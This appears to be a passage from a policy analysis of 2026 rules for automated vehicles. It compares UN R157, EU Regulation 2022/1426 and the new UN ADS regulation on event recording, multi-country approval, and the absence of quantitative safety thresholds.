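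The EU version also changes event recording to include requests to the remote operator, the operator's inputs and the vehicle's position. It recommends a capacity of 2,500 entries for six months of use, the same figures as in R157's footnote and the Japanese standard.

Neither R157's recorder nor the EU's has to store what the sensors saw. A May 2026 proposal for the UN's global text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would go further and specify images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators could use these images to check whether cones were visible when a car entered a closure, instead of having to ask the maker.

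### One approval and many traffic codes

One approval can cover dozens of countries whose traffic rules differ. German drivers, for instance, must leave a corridor for emergency vehicles between the left-hand lane and the one beside it as soon as traffic slows to a crawl. British motorways have no such rule, and traffic there drives on the left, so a single test drive cannot check a car against both countries' rules.

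R157's form lists the countries whose rules the maker says the system was assessed against. The dispute in 2026 was over how much other countries should learn before an approval. Under an earlier proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the maker would give the authority a summary for each territory covering its traffic-rule assessment, its testing there and how safely people drive there. The authority would notify the other countries at least 30 days in advance. OICA and CLEPA, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, opposed compulsory advance notice and offered instead to share documentation and a list of compliant territories.

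According to GlobalAutoRegs, the associations' own proposal in July nevertheless gave the receiving authorities 30 days to comment on how the granting authority interprets the regulation. Unresolved disputes would go through the Agreement's existing procedure, and the UN working party on automated vehicles would periodically review the arrangement.

This gives countries a right to be consulted but no veto. A country that thinks the maker has misunderstood its emergency-corridor rules can say so, but the granting authority decides, and other countries must then accept the approval or start a dispute. Consultation should at least catch obvious errors early, because national officials know their own traffic rules better than a foreign testing body does.

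The same question is likely to come up again under the ADS regulation, and to matter more, because cities have far more local rules than motorways. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approval. The United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is reasonable for a country that only recognises a certificate, but it means a country could have driverless cars on its roads and no official of its own who can assess them.

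Germany's two-part system handles this better than a single approval can. One authority approves the vehicle, and another, which knows the local streets, approves the operating area. The drawback is that an operator needs a new area approval for each place it wants to serve.

### What remains of R157

R157 remains in use alongside the new rules. EU law still relies on it for cars that hand control back to a driver, and the UN working party approved two more amendments to it in September 2026, three months after WP.29 adopted the ADS regulation. If the proposed exemption for systems approved under the ADS regulation takes effect, a manufacturer could seek approval for a motorway system under either regulation.

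Many parts of R157 reappear in the later rules, though not the same parts in each.

| Element of R157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN texts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful human driver | One input to the maker's acceptance criteria, with accident data and the state of technology | Minimum level of performance |
| Transition demand to a driver | Dropped; handover only at a standstill | General requirements on interaction with users |
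| Cut-in formula | Kept, with a shorter delay and a version for standing passengers | No fixed figure |
| Compulsory physical tests | Kept and extended to junctions, cyclists and roadworks | Left largely to the authority |
| Simulation | May not replace the compulsory physical tests | Part of the evidence if the maker shows it is credible |
| Safety management system | Certificate valid for at most three years | Periodic internal and external audits |

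The EU regulation is closer to R157. It copies much of the audit annex, including the three-part file, and refers to R157 directly for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways. It also requires manufacturers to take into account the state of technology as well as the skill of a careful driver, which the JRC had wanted R157 to do in 2020.

The UN texts kept the principle of the careful driver but dropped the formulas. A formula written for a motorway cut-in does not transfer to a crowded junction, and a regulation that covers everything from quadricycles to lorries would need hundreds of them. The drawback is that authorities may disagree about the same failure. R157's formula requires two authorities that see a car fail to avoid a cut-in at 9 metres to reach the same verdict, whereas under the ADS regulation each will judge the maker's argument for itself.

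Older rules also needed amending, because many assume a driver. R152, for example, requires a car to warn the driver before it brakes automatically. WP.29 amended about 90 UN regulations in June 2026 so they can apply to vehicles without driver controls, according to UN News.

### No figure for acceptable risk

Sidley notes that the draft global regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. US law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective, so the firm considers it almost certain that the country will not adopt the text as it stands. Not all American officials see the approach as a weakness. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, told NHTSA that it supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

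China's representative welcomed the UN drafts in January 2026 but said that more needed to be done. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's planned national regulation builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions. Carmakers that want to sell in China will probably have to meet both. The UN texts contain no test values, so if the Chinese provisions include them, those values could become the practical benchmark for other countries too.

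Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". Nothing in the regulation's text contradicts him, but without a figure it is hard to say what level of safety he means.

The EU comes closest to setting a numerical safety target. A footnote to its regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for putting a driverless system on the market. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it.

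No maker could prove this figure before sale, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need five and a half years. The fleet size is realistic, because EU law has capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the cap with automated valet parking, in which cars move at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in their path.

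A threshold for less severe crashes would be easier to enforce. Suppose the limit were one injury crash per million kilometres. The same fleet, averaging 20 km/h, would cover five million kilometres in 17 days. If its crash rate were exactly at the limit, it would average five injury crashes over that distance and have only about a 3 per cent chance of ten or more. Ten crashes would therefore give the authority good reason to investigate within three weeks of the launch.

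That is an argument for putting the number in the monitoring rules, where an authority can check it, as well as in the approval. A low average could hide a dangerous weakness at roadworks, which is why R157 and the EU regulation also require a comparison for each relevant scenario. Operators would dispute who caused each crash, too. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete "collision" from the guidance on the ADS rules as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or the fault of others. That reasoning is sound for any single crash, but across a whole fleet the count is still the best early sign that something is wrong, so authorities should receive the full count, whoever was to blame.

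The draft guidance includes thresholds for the events that manufacturers must report, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafting group met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan a second phase of work, and GlobalAutoRegs lists its first session for December in The Hague.
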